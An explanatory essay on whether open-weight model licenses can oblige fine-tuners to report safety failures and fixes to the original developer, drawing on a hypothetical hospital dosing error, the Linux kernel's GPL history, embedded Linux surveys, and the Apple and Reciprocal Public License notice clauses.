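# Can Model Licenses Bring Downstream Safety Fixes Back to the Original Developer?

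## What a model license can ask of people who modify the model

A model license states what other people may do with a trained AI model and what they must do in return. It matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. After releasing such a model, the developer mostly loses track of it, and so misses the faults other people find and the fixes they make. One possible remedy is a license that requires people to share this knowledge. The usual precedent is the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, whose license (the GNU General Public License, or GPL) requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source code under the same terms.

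### A dosing error in a hospital

A hypothetical firm makes software for hospitals. It downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on drug references and clinical notes so that ward staff can ask it about prescriptions. During testing, a pharmacist asks about warfarin, a blood thinner, for a 75-year-old woman with chronic kidney disease and a history of falls. The model recommends a standard dose and doesn't mention the danger of internal bleeding. The firm trains the model on several hundred corrected answers written by its pharmacists, and the error stops appearing in its tests. As a precaution, it also adds a filter that sends dosing questions about patients with poor kidney function to a human.

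The firm is invented, but the patient comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which uses her to show that even an experienced doctor needs time and care to judge such an answer. A developer that tests its model without pharmacists would probably miss the error.

The original developer, the organization that trained and released the base model, learns none of this. Its last contact with the firm was the download, and if the firm got its copy from someone else's page, the two had no contact at all. The model runs on the hospital's own servers, so the developer never sees the questions and answers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, lists this loss of visibility among the risks of open release. By contrast,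 a company that serves its model over the internet can watch for problems and roll out a correction to everyone at once.

Closer monitoring would not help the developer much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that model-hosting sites publish figures on downloads and queries, because the developers of open models may be poorly placed to track their impact. Such figures would show how widely a model is used, but not that it gets warfarin wrong. Tse and colleagues add that developers can inspect modified versions that other people host publicly, but concede that this does not close the gap. The developer could not inspect the hospital firm's version this way, because it is not public.

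A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller dataset, and a fine-tuner is anyone who does this to a released model. "Upstream" means toward the original developer, and "downstream" means toward fine-tuners and users. An "open-weight" release usually includes less than an "open source" one, because developers who release weights commonly keep the training data and training code to themselves, so the hospital firm often cannot check where a fault came from.

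The developer has reason to want to hear about the warfarin error whether it came from the base model or from the firm's changes. If it came from the base model, other products built on that model probably share it. But the firm may have caused it by fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets unintentionally weakened a model's safety training, and a developer that heard the same complaint from many fine-tuners would learn how fragile its safety training is. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that original developers lack the capacity and sector knowledge to adapt a model to every field, and that those who do adapt it can find safety problems and work out remedies. They support this with a hypothetical cybersecurity firm but don't count how often it happens, and most of their paper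 concerns the harm that modifications can do. What fine-tuners know is therefore plausibly valuable to the original developer, but how valuable is unknown.

Even with this knowledge, the developer could correct its next release but not the copies already in use, because their owners would have to choose to adopt the new version.

### Permission, promise and condition

Copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy, modify and distribute it. A copyright license permits others to do some of those things. A contract is an agreement in which the parties make promises to each other. One document often contains both, and people call the whole document "the license", but the two apply to different people.

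A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that people regularly re-upload models with the license terms altered or left out. If the hospital firm downloaded such a copy, it may never have agreed to the terms. A copyright license doesn't need the firm's agreement. Chae, Kim and colleagues, in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), describe open-source licenses as one-sided grants, under which a person who copies the work without meeting the terms has no permission, whether or not they clicked to accept. This advantage disappears if copyright doesn't cover model weights, which Henderson and Lemley think is likely in the United States.

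A term in a copyright license can be a condition or a promise, which lawyers call a covenant. Permission depends on meeting the conditions, but a licensee who breaks a covenant still has permission and has only breached a contract.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a decision by the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, shows why it matters whether a license term is a condition or a promise. Robert Jacobsen managed a project that gave away software for programming the chips in model trains. A competing company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or the description of changes that the license required. The lower court treated those terms as promises and refused to order the company to stop. The appeals court disagreed because the license allowed people to modify and distribute the software "provided that" they met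 its terms, and under California law those words normally create a condition. A company that ignored the terms was outside the license and could face a claim for copyright infringement. The appeals court sent the case back for further findings, and the parties settled in 2010, according to Creative Commons' summary of the case.

On the day of the ruling, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, explained that damages for infringement are often larger than damages for breach of contract, that the winner of an infringement case can seek its legal fees, and that the rules for getting a court order differ. The gap in damages is especially wide when the work is given away free. Both sides in Jacobsen's case admitted that there might be no way to calculate damages for breach of contract. A hospital firm that broke its promise to report dosing errors might therefore owe the developer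 almost nothing in contract damages.

A developer might naturally, then, label its reporting duty a condition. EFF saw a danger in this, and asked what would stop a software company from making it a condition that users wear pink bunny ears on Tuesdays. Another appeals court partly answered that question in 2010, in a dispute over a program that played the game World of Warcraft automatically. Under the court's test, as described in the law firm Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011), breaking a license term is infringement only if the user goes beyond the license's scope in a way that involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. The program broke the game's terms of use but neither copied nor altered the game, so there was no infringement.

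A duty to report fits this test badly, because the firm doesn't copy anything by keeping quiet about warfarin. A drafter could attach the duty to an act that copyright does cover, for instance by allowing the firm to distribute a modified model only after it has reported every dangerous failure it knows of. Neither case involved a clause like that, and the clause would do little about a failure that the firm discovers after delivering its last copy.

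### The kinds of clause

The sample sentences below are illustrations, much shorter than real license terms.

| Clause | Sample |
|---|---|
| Permissive terms | "You may use, modify and redistribute the model for any purpose if you keep this notice with every copy." |
| Use restriction | "You may not use the model to set a patient's dose without a clinician's review, and you must bind later recipients to this rule." |
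| Share-alike | "If you distribute a modified version, you must offer it, with the materials needed to change it further, under this same license." |
| Reporting | "If the model gives you dangerous output, you must send us, within thirty days, a description that lets us reproduce it." |
| Grant-back | "You give us a free and permanent right to use and release any improvement you make to the model." |

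Permissive licenses are the most common. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had permissive licenses as of January 2026, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT. Under these licenses, the hospital firm must preserve the developer's notice but has few other obligations to the developer.

Use restrictions address safety most directly, but they only forbid the firm from doing certain things. The sample restriction in the table might have kept a patient from harm, but the developer would still have learned nothing. Developers often put such restrictions in an acceptable use policy, which 21.2% of the 500 models had.

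Share-alike is the general form of copyleft, the approach behind the GPL. The duty to share usually applies only when someone distributes a modified work, and it benefits the people who receive that work. If the firm ships its corrected model to twenty hospitals, it must give those hospitals the materials and the license. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own wards has no such duty because it distributes nothing. Only the reporting clause requires anyone to contact the original developer. The grant-back clause can give the developer rights in an improvement that the developer never sees.

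### Publication, permission and delivery

People who say that a license "brings changes back" often conflate three results. Publication puts a change where the public can find it. Permission gives the original developer the legal right to use the change. Delivery gets the change, or a description of it, to the original developer. The hospital firm could bring about any one of these without the other two.

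Suppose a downstream developer uploads its corrected model to Hugging Face under a license that forbids commercial use. The fix is then public, but a commercial developer would have to notice it among the many models on the site, and the license would still bar them from building it into a product. Williams and colleagues cite a figure of more than 900,000 models on the site by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of other models.

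Suppose the base model's license has a grant-back clause, and the firm keeps its modified version on its own servers. The developer then has all the rights it needs to use the firm's fix, but does not know that the fix exists.

The firm's chief pharmacist might instead email the corrected answers to a contact at the developer, under a confidentiality agreement that lets the recipient read them but not train on them.

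The license in the model-train case shows that a real license can secure one of these results without the others. Anyone who changed the software had to mark the changes and then do at least one of four things. One option could be met either by posting the changes publicly or by allowing the copyright holder to include them in the standard version. Another was to use the changed software only within one's own organization, which gave Jacobsen neither public changes nor permission to include them. The court still wrote that the terms let a copyright holder learn how people use the software and benefit from their knowledge. That is true when someone publishes their changes and the copyright holder looks at them, but none of the four options required anyone to send their changes to Jacobsen.

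### Failure reports and safety fixes

The firm has two things that the developer might want. The first is a failure report, which describes the harmful behavior in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. For the warfarin error, it would contain the question, the model's answer, the version and settings, and a note on whether the unmodified base model makes the same mistake. The second is a safety fix, the change that reduces the behavior. The firm's fix consists of new weights, the corrected answers used to produce them, and a filter that sits outside the model.

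A report of an error takes little effort to write and gives away little of the firm's work. The developer rarely needs permission to use it, because copyright does not cover facts or discoveries, and a developer that learns of an error can generally act on that knowledge unless it has agreed to keep it secret. The report still has to reach the developer, and publishing it can do harm if an attacker could exploit the failure before anyone corrects it. A fix also has to reach the developer, but the developer needs permission to use it, and the corrected answers may be the most valuable thing the firm has made. A firm may also have only one of the two, since it may find an error it cannot repair, or remove an error it never noticed by training on better data.

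### What a license clause depends on

For a clause to bring the warfarin error, or its repair, back to the original developer, all of the following have to hold:

- The clause binds the firm, even if the firm got its copy from a third party.
- Something that the firm actually does triggers the duty. A duty that begins with distribution never reaches a hospital that keeps its version in-house.
- Somebody can notice when the firm stays silent.
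- What the firm sends is usable: the developer can reproduce the failure, or apply the fix to its own model.
- The duty is light enough that the firm does not simply choose another model that comes without it.

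## The Linux kernel: what copyleft required and why fixes came back

Version 2 of the GPL, the copyleft license that covers the Linux kernel, requires companies to give source code to their customers, but it doesn't require them to send anything to the kernel's maintainers. People often credit the license for the thousands of changes that companies send in every few months. But companies have a separate reason to send them, which is that a private change costs them money every time they move to a newer kernel.

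### What version 2 of the GPL requires

Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into a binary, the form a computer runs. Someone who has only the binary can use the software but can hardly change it, so the GPL's main requirement concerns source code. Suppose a company that makes home internet routers edits the kernel to work around a fault in a network chip.

Editing the kernel does not by itself oblige anyone to release the source. The Free Software Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL* says that people and companies may change a program and use it privately without ever releasing it. The foundation wrote the license, so its reading carries some weight. The router company could run the edited kernel on every computer it owns without showing anyone the source. Under version 2, it could even run the kernel on servers that outsiders use over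 the internet, because the outsiders never receive a copy.

The duty begins when the company ships a router with the edited kernel inside. The Free Software Foundation's *The GNU General Public License* lets people distribute binaries "provided that you also do one of the following", and the appeals court in the model-train case read "provided that" as a condition. The company can either supply the complete source code with the router or include a written offer of the source. According to GNU Octave's *3. DISTRIBUTION*, a copy of that part of the license, the offer must stay open for at least three years and extend to "any third party", for no more than the cost of copying.

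If the company ships the source with the router, it does not have to give the source to anyone else. If it chooses the written offer, anyone may request the source. The foundation explains that this lets people who got their copy second-hand order it too. A kernel maintainer could also ask, but only as a member of the public, and only after learning that the router exists and contains a change worth having. The company would then send the whole modified program, but would not have to say which lines deal with the faulty chip or why. The maintainer would have to work that out by comparing the code with the standard kernel.

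The maintainer would at least be free to use the result. Anyone who releases a modified version must license it to "all third parties", which the Free Software Foundation takes to mean everyone, though it adds that "this does not require you to do anything physically for them." The GPL therefore gives the original developers permission to use released changes, but only partly ensures that changes are published. A programmer who adapts the kernel for a single client can promise not to give the code to anyone else without the client's consent. The client has the right to publish the code, but the foundation expects that the client probably won't.

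Copyleft deliberately does not require people to send their changes to the original author. The foundation regards a program as nonfree if its users have to notify a particular person or group. It also rejects licenses under which modified versions must go through the original author, and some earlier licenses did require notice to the author. It objects that such a scheme works only while the author keeps up with maintenance and attends to every user's needs, and that it stops users from helping each other directly. These are strong reasons not to make the author a gatekeeper, but weaker reasons to reject a rule that lets people publish whatever they like and requires them to send the author a copy. If the author lost interest, that rule would stop being useful but would not harm users. The foundation's ban on compulsory notice still excludes it.

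### Linksys and the missing source code

Linksys sold a wireless router called the WRT54G. *The Default Router* (Smith, 2021) traces how it became famous for software that Linksys had not meant to advertise. Andrew Miklas, a contributor to the Linux kernel mailing list, suspected that the router ran Linux and got a Linksys employee to confirm it. Linksys had published no source code, and Miklas's contact eventually stopped replying. Miklas told the mailing list, and the technology site Slashdot picked up the story. Linksys released the source within about a month of the Slashdot post.

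Cisco, a networking company, had bought Linksys in 2003 and may not have known about the problem. Linksys bought its chips from Broadcom, which had outsourced the software to a developer overseas. Heather Meeker, a lawyer whom Smith quotes, concluded that Cisco would have had to check three levels of suppliers to find the Linux code. The license gave the router's buyers a right to the source code, but an outsider had to notice that it was missing.

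Hobbyists used the release to build replacement software for the router. Projects such as OpenWrt and Tomato added features that Linksys had never offered and made a cheap home router more like business equipment. Cisco then tried to escape the openness that the license had forced on it by moving the product away from Linux and cutting its memory, which made such replacements harder to install. After complaints, it brought Linux back in a separate model, the WRT54GL, which was still earning millions of dollars a year in 2016.

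Linksys released the source to the public, but it didn't have to send anything to the kernel's maintainers, and it didn't do so with the release. Some of the code seems to have reached the kernel anyway. The kernel file that reads a Broadcom router's stored settings carries a 2005 copyright notice from Broadcom and a 2006 notice from Felix Fietkau, an OpenWrt developer, which suggests that a volunteer adapted vendor code for the kernel. Broadcom kept the source for its wireless chip driver closed, though this was the part that had interested Miklas, so outside programmers worked out how the chip behaved and wrote their own driver.

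The Linksys violations continued. *The FSF raises the stakes for Cisco* (Corbet, 2008) describes a pattern in which a new product would appear without source, the copyright holders would negotiate a release that was sometimes incomplete, and the next product would have the same problem. On December 11, 2008, the Free Software Foundation sued Cisco. The suit concerned programs other than the kernel, including a compiler and a download tool, whose copyrights the foundation held, though it is often told as part of the kernel's history. The article also notes that Cisco was already an active contributor to the kernel. The company was therefore sending changes upstream by choice while its subsidiary failed to give customers the source it owed them.

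The two sides settled in May 2009. According to the foundation's account, quoted in Proskauer (2009), Cisco agreed to appoint a director who would supervise Linksys's compliance and report on it periodically to the foundation, to tell earlier buyers about their rights, to keep the source for the foundation's programs on its website, and to pay an undisclosed sum. None of the announced terms required Cisco to send improvements to any project.

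### Who sends changes to the kernel

The kernel's maintainers nevertheless receive an enormous number of changes, mostly from paid developers. AIwire (2013) reported that paid developers made about 80% of contributions, even if everyone of unknown affiliation was counted as unpaid. *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) attributes 4.2% of the changes in that release to people with no employer and 11.7% to people whose affiliation is unknown, which leaves about 84% for consultants and people with a known employer. Intel contributed the most of any company, at 10.8%, followed by Google, AMD, Red Hat and Qualcomm.

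The volume has grown during 2026. The table counts individual changes that entered the standard kernel, the version that its creator, Linus Torvalds, releases.

| Kernel release | Date | Changes | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.19 | February 2026 | 14,344 | 2,141 |
| 7.0 | April 2026 | 14,251 | 2,362 |
| 7.2 | August 2026 | 16,418 | 2,652 |
| 7.3 | October 2026 | 18,765 | 3,021 |

*Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) gives the figures for 6.19, and *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives those for 7.3, the largest release so far. The row for 7.2 comes from a page that BayLibre (2026), a software company, published about its own 199 changes and its rank as the 18th most active company. BayLibre clearly regards contributing as good advertising, a motive unrelated to any license duty.

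Corbet followed 5,424 people who first contributed to the kernel between 2019 and 2022, and found that 36% never contributed to another release. Someone can evidently get a single fix into the kernel without becoming a regular contributor.

These statistics count the changes that reached the kernel but omit those that companies made and didn't send back. One has to ask the companies to learn whether the kernel receives most of the available fixes or a small part of them.

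### What embedded Linux firms revealed

The economist Joachim Henkel did so in the early 2000s. He studied "embedded Linux", versions of Linux for devices with a specific purpose, such as phones, video recorders and industrial machines. Companies rather than hobbyists wrote nearly all of this software, and many of these companies competed with each other.

Henkel (2003) interviewed twenty people for *Software Development in Embedded Linux*, eleven of them from firms that worked on embedded Linux. A typical firm adapted the system for a device maker and gave the source only to that paying customer. When the device went on sale, its buyers became entitled to the source as well, so the complete code usually became public after about a year. The GPL allowed this delay, which gave the firms a long head start by the standards of their business.

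*Patterns of Free Revealing* (Henkel, 2004) reports a later online survey with 268 valid responses. On average, firms revealed 49% of the code they had developed, but the share varied so much that the average does not describe a typical firm. Firms protected the rest while still complying with the GPL. They could delay release, restrict it to customers, or ship a driver (software that lets an operating system control hardware) only as a binary. Shipping binary-only drivers was common but disputed.

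The survey also listed twelve possible reasons for contributing code to public projects and asked respondents how far they agreed with each. *The Jukebox Mode of Innovation* (Henkel, 2006) reports the results for two. Of 134 respondents, 69.7% agreed that their firm contributed because other developers fix bugs and reveal the fixes, and 11.5% disagreed. For the second reason, that others develop the code further and reveal the results, 67.9% agreed. These firms expected something in return, mainly from other firms.

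Henkel's papers seem to conflict on how much of this was voluntary. *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006), an analysis of the same number of responses, describes firms that contribute "without being obliged to do so". A later paper that Henkel co-authored explains in a footnote that most respondents had built on Linux in a way that obliged them to disclose their source, and that they could choose only the timing. Both statements can be true because the firms eventually had to give source to their customers, but did not have to give it to the public immediately, or to any project at all.

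The 49% figure therefore measures something between legal compliance and generosity. It also has narrower limits:

- It rests on what respondents reported about their own firms.
- It measures a share of code. A firm could reveal half its code and still keep its most important fixes, or do the reverse.
- It covers public projects outside the kernel, such as a small set of command-line tools called BusyBox, so it is not the share that reached the kernel's maintainers.
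- It is more than twenty years old.

Even so, the survey shows firms complying with a copyleft license while holding back about half of their work for at least some time.

### Drivers that the license did not reach

Code that the GPL does not cover offers a cleaner test of voluntary sharing. *The emergence of openness* (Henkel, Schöberl and Alexy, 2014) studies such a case in the market for computer components, among makers of processors, single-board computers and data acquisition cards. These products all need drivers to work with Linux. Most people in the industry did not regard such a driver as a modified version of the kernel, so a company could ship the binary and keep the source secret. The paper acknowledges some controversy over this reading, but keeping driver source secret was accepted practice.

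They identified 267 firms that seemed to make such components for Linux. Excluding firms that they could not reach, that did not work on Linux or that refused to take part left 192 to survey. They also conducted sixteen interviews in 2005 and 2006, half with component makers and half with device manufacturers, the component makers' main customers.

The interviews suggest that the pressure to release driver source began with customers. Device manufacturers had always had a use for the source, because it let them fix faults and adapt the driver themselves. They rarely asked for it while they used proprietary operating systems, because component makers told them that other companies' rights prevented its release. One American manufacturer said that "Windows customers certainly don't expect to get the source code." With Linux, that excuse often no longer applied, and customers who could read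 the rest of the system expected to read the driver too. Enough of them asked that component makers had to decide whether secrecy was worth it. Some released the source for one driver, found that it helped their business, and released more. Eventually, component makers competed partly on openness.

So companies opened code that no license obliged them to open. The license still mattered, because it helped make Linux a system whose source people could expect to see, and they came to expect the same of drivers. A permissive license might have created the same expectation, but the study can't test this because all of its drivers were for Linux. Its interviews explain why the companies gave source to customers, but they explain less about why anyone would work to get a change into the standard kernel. The drawbacks of keeping a change out of the kernel matter more there.

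### The cost of a private patch

A patch is a set of edits to source code. A company that keeps a patch private has to reapply it whenever it moves to a newer kernel. Henkel found that embedded Linux firms usually built the next version of their system from a new copy of standard Linux rather than by updating their last version. This kept them compatible with everyone else's work, but they had to adapt every private change to the new code and test it again.

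Once a patch is in the standard kernel, other people do much of this work. Kernel developers often change the functions that one part of the kernel uses to call another, and whoever makes such a change normally updates the code that depends on it. In release 7.0, for example, Kees Cook introduced a new way for kernel code to request memory and, as Corbet reports, changed thousands of places where the code requests it. Companies whose drivers were already in the kernel didn't have to make those edits themselves. If such a change breaks a company's private driver, the company has to find and fix the problem itself.

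A simple rule follows. Let *n* be the number of later kernel releases that a company will adopt, *m* the cost of carrying the patch to each one, *c* the cost of getting the patch accepted, and *s* the value of keeping it secret. The company gains by contributing if

*n* × *m* > *c* + *s*.

The left side is what the company saves, and the right side is what it spends and gives up. The numbers below are invented, and both sides are measured in days of an engineer's work.

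| Situation | *n* × *m* | *c* + *s* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A router gets a new kernel every year for six years, and the patch fixes an ordinary fault | 6 × 3 = 18 | 8 + 4 = 12 | Contribute |
| The same router, but the patch makes it faster than its rivals | 6 × 3 = 18 | 8 + 15 = 23 | Keep it private |
| A cheap device never gets a new kernel | 0 × 3 = 0 | 8 + 0 = 8 | Keep it private |

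In the first case, the company saves six days by contributing. In the second, secrecy is worth more to the company than the work it would save by contributing. The third company has no secret to protect, but contributing wouldn't save it any future work, so it would gain nothing from spending eight days working with the kernel's maintainers.

The third case also describes many forks. A fork is a copy of a project that someone develops separately. Each difference from the standard version adds work when the fork's owners update from it, so owners who keep updating have a reason to send their fixes back. Owners who never update avoid that work, but they lose this reason and miss the fixes that others make. This is a plausible reason for fixes to stay in abandoned device software even when the license lets everyone use them.

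Copyleft affects the rule through *s*, the value of secrecy. Suppose the company in the second case has to give the source to its customers. Its rivals can then get the source by buying a router, so the patch stays secret only until the product ships. If that reduces *s* from fifteen days to five, the right side falls to thirteen and the company gains by contributing. The license doesn't require the company to send the patch to the kernel's maintainers, but it removes most of the reason for withholding it. It doesn't change the incentive for a company that uses its version only in-house.

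The rule leaves out the chance of rejection. The maintainers can reject a patch, and a company may rewrite it several times without success. If *p* is the probability of acceptance, the condition becomes *p* × *n* × *m* > *c* + *s*, assuming that a rejected patch takes as much work to prepare and is no longer secret. In the first case, a 60% chance of acceptance reduces the expected saving from 18 days to 10.8, which is less than the 12 days on the other side of the inequality. The same company might contribute to a responsive project but not to a slow one.

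It also leaves out help from others, who may improve the contributed code or find mistakes in it. The survey respondents gave this as a major reason for revealing their work. This benefit belongs on the left side, as does the advertising value that BayLibre seems to see in its ranking. Both are hard to measure in engineer-days, so the rule is better for explaining which changes a company will probably send than for predicting how many.

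Handling patches also takes work from maintainers, and that work has become harder to ignore. In the 7.3 cycle, according to Vaughan-Nichols, the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski reported merging 632 patches for the fixes stream and 648 for the next release. Kicinski estimated that a third to a half of the second group looked like low-priority fixes and cleanups produced by AI. "We are completely overwhelmed, of course," he wrote, although the maintainers were using several AI models to help with reviews. AI makes a patch easier to write, which lowers *c* for the sender, but somebody still has to decide whether the patch is correct and worth having. A duty to send every change upstream would give maintainers more patches to review, and senders would have little reason to sort them first.

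The hospital firm with the warfarin correction faces a similar calculation. Each time it adopts a new version of the base model, it may have to repeat the training and the tests. Sending the correction upstream would save that work only if the developer could, and reliably did, build it into the next version. If the firm expects to keep its current model for years, or to repeat the work anyway, sending the correction upstream would save it almost nothing.

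### Did copyleft work by reassuring companies?

An alternative explanation gives the license more credit. It holds that copyleft mattered because it assured companies that a competitor could not take their contributions, improve them and sell the result as a closed product. The Free Software Foundation recommends the GPL for this reason, since it spares developers from competing with "a proprietary modified version of your own work". A company unwilling to help a rival for nothing might agree if the rival had to share its improvements too.

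The survey is consistent with this. Two thirds of respondents said they contributed because others develop the code further and reveal the results, and the GPL makes it more likely that others will. But companies could expect the same without a license if their competitors also saved money by contributing, and the survey does not show why respondents expected it.

Henkel built a mathematical model of the second possibility. In this "jukebox model", two firms compete on product quality, and each product needs two technologies. The firms have different needs, so the technology that matters most to one matters less to the other. Each firm can develop a technology itself or adopt its rival's version for free if the rival has revealed it. The model is named after a jukebox in a bar, where each person pays for the song they want to hear and everyone gets to listen to all of them.

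Henkel first assumes that both firms must reveal what they develop. For most of the values he considers, there is an equilibrium in which each firm specializes in one technology and adopts the other from its rival. In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing its own decision alone. If the firms' needs differ enough and competition between them is not too strong, profits and quality are both higher than when everything stays secret. Henkel then lets the firms choose whether to reveal. There are still equilibria in which both do, even though they play only once and neither can punish the other later. In such conditions, a license that compels sharing adds little, because the firms would share anyway.

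Henkel's interviews suggest that embedded Linux met these conditions. One device manufacturer called the market "so extremely fragmented that no solution fits all needs". A software vendor said it would build whatever a customer needed without waiting for somebody else to do it. A firm also gained less from keeping code secret if rivals could rarely use it without altering it.

But the model assumes that a firm either adopts its rival's technology completely or develops its own from scratch. Copyleft is meant to stop a firm from taking a rival's code, adding a private improvement and selling the combination, and no firm in the model can do this. The model therefore shows that sharing can survive without being required, but it doesn't show that closed copies pose no threat to companies.

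Projects with permissive licenses offer a more direct comparison, because companies contribute to them even though competitors could use the code in closed products. Companies have long supported the Apache web server, for example. Henkel describes how IBM combined it with its own commercial server software, so IBM had an interest in the free part working well. LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, also has a permissive license, and employees of Apple, Google and other companies have written much of it.

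Companies also contribute to Apache and LLVM, which have permissive licenses, so copyleft isn't necessary for company contributions. It could still affect them, though. Apache and LLVM differ from the kernel in their users, their technology and the work needed to maintain a private version, and any of these differences could mask the license's effect. A fair comparison would need the same kernel under a permissive license, which doesn't exist. Some companies may well have invested in Linux earlier, or more heavily, because the GPL kept competitors from distributing closed versions of it.

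Even then, reassurance would only partly explain why fixes came back. A company that wanted protection against closed copies could publish its patch under the GPL on its own website. It would get the same protection as in the standard kernel without having to argue with the maintainers, but it would have to maintain the patch itself.

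## Earlier licenses that required improvements to be sent to the licensor

Companies sent their kernel patches upstream although the GPL did not require them to. A few other software licenses did require users to tell the original author about changes. Apple wrote one in 1999, and the software company Technical Pursuit wrote another soon afterwards. Critics objected to both because they did not consider software on such terms free. Patent owners have used a related term, the grant-back clause, for much longer, and competition law distinguishes its milder forms from those most likely to do harm.

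### Apple's web form

Version 1.0 of the Apple Public Source License covered the parts of the Mac operating system whose source code Apple released. Its main duties began when someone "deployed" the code, which Apple (1999) defined as any use or distribution other than internal research and development. A company that merely ran a modified copy in its own offices was deploying it, and had to:

- publish the source code of its changes online, under Apple's license, for as long as it used the code and for at least twelve months;
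- tell Apple and others how to obtain the changes, by filling in a form on Apple's website;
- give Apple a free, permanent and irrevocable right to use the changes and license them to others.

The license required modifiers to publish their changes, give Apple permission to use them, and tell Apple where to find them. Apple would still have to fetch the changes and work out whether they were any good. Modifiers also had to document every change and its date, which would have helped.

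Under terms like these, a hospital that fine-tuned a model for its own wards would have to publish its version and notify the developer as soon as staff began using it. The GPL would require nothing of that hospital. Apple's trigger covers this case, but its legal basis is weaker. The clause allowed deployment "provided that" people met the terms, and the court in the model-train case read that wording as a condition. But Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation, objected that Apple was trying to set conditions on simply running software. He understood US copyright law to allow this only if encryption or a license manager enforced the conditions. The later ruling on the World of Warcraft program raises a similar doubt, because breaking a term is infringement only if it involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights.

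Apple revised the license several times. According to the Free Software Foundation's *The Problems with older versions of the Apple Public Source License (APSL)*, version 1.2, released in January 2001, fixed two of the three faults that the foundation considered fatal. The remaining fault was the duty to publish any modified version that an organization deployed, which suggests that Apple had dropped or softened the duty to notify Apple. But JT Smith, writing on Linux.com, quotes Evan Leibovitch of ZDNet as saying that people still had to register even internal changes with Apple. Both accounts could be right if Apple had reworded the duty in a way that the foundation could accept. Version 2.0 narrowed the kind of deployment that triggered the duties, and *FSF's Opinion of the Apple Public Source License (APSL) 2.0* accepts it as a free software license.

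### The Reciprocal Public License

Technical Pursuit wrote the *Reciprocal Public License 1.5* (2007) to close what it saw as a loophole. Companies could profit from open-source software without releasing their improvements, as long as they didn't distribute the software to anyone else. The license's preamble says that bug fixes and extensions "were not consistently finding their way back into the community". Under its remedy, users "have to start sharing the software" once they start running it.

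Technical Pursuit's earlier *Reciprocal Public License 1.1* came closer to requiring companies to send improvements to the licensor. A company had to notify the licensor directly within a month of first deploying a modified version. Version 1.5 required a public announcement instead.

| | Apple 1.0 | Reciprocal 1.1 | Reciprocal 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt uses | Internal research and development | Research; an individual's private, non-commercial use | Same as 1.1 |
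| Who must hear | Apple and third parties, through Apple's form | The licensor | The "software community", through a post that search engines can find |
| Deadline for notice | None stated | One month after first deployment | One month after first deployment |
| What the notice contains | How to obtain the changes | The new version's name, a description, and how to obtain the source and updates | A description and how to obtain the source |

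Version 1.1 let people who could not reach the licensor post the notice publicly instead. The problem came up again in 2009, when William Edney, who had submitted version 1.5 for approval, described its announcement rule on a mailing list about open-source licenses. Flaschen (2009) replied in *faq* that this was very different from sending code to the original author, "who may now be impossible to find". The new wording avoids that difficulty, but a licensor who wants to learn about a fix has to go looking for it.

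Nobody seems to have published how many notices Apple or Technical Pursuit received. The two licenses therefore show how to draft such a duty and how people react to it, but not whether it brings back useful fixes.

### Privacy and central control

The Free Software Foundation's first objection to Apple's license concerned privacy. The foundation holds that freedom to change a program includes freedom to change it for one's own purposes without telling anyone. A duty to disclose changes once they are in use takes away part of that freedom because it covers private changes. This argument is strongest for people who modify software for personal use at home, whom Apple's license did not clearly exempt. It is weaker for companies that run their business on the software, and the Reciprocal Public License exempts personal use but not business use. The foundation rejects that distinction because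 it believes organizations are entitled to the same privacy.

Its second objection, "central control", was that everyone who released or used a modified version had to notify one particular organization. This is a separate complaint, since a license could require either notice or publication alone. Stallman initially considered the notice requirement less serious. In *Apple and Open Source*, a message written nine days after the date on Apple's license, Stallman (1999) called private modification "an essential privacy right", but thought the duty to notify a specific party was "perhaps not fatal, but I have a bad feeling about it." The foundation is firmer in its published commentary, where it lists the notice requirement among the flaws that would each make the license unacceptable.

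The Free Software Foundation has applied the rule to several licenses. Its *Various Licenses and Comments about Them* rejects the Open Public License, which required people to send every published modified version to an initial developer, and the Oculus Rift software development kit license, which required modifiers to send their versions to Oculus on demand. It still lists the Reciprocal Public License as nonfree, partly for requiring notice to the original developer. That reason applies to version 1.1 but not to version 1.5. The foundation's other two objections, to limits on price and to compulsory publication of privately used versions, don't depend on the notice requirement.

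A lesser complaint was that Apple took broader rights in other people's changes than it gave them in its own code. The foundation called this unfair, but treated it as a practical problem that a license could have and still be free.

### The castaway and the dissident

Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a version of Linux, includes only software that meets its Free Software Guidelines. The *DFSG and Software License FAQ (Draft)* describes the thought experiments that contributors to Debian's legal mailing list use to test licenses.

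The desert island test checks whether a software license is free by imagining a castaway who has a solar-powered computer and some friends but no way to send messages. The license passes only if the castaway can modify the software and share it with those friends. A license that requires changes to be sent to the author fails, even if the author has to ask first, because the castaway might receive the request and be unable to answer. The Debian Wiki credits the test to Thomas Bushnell, who imagined the maintainer of the text editor vim flying over the island and dropping a note that demanded everyone's changes.

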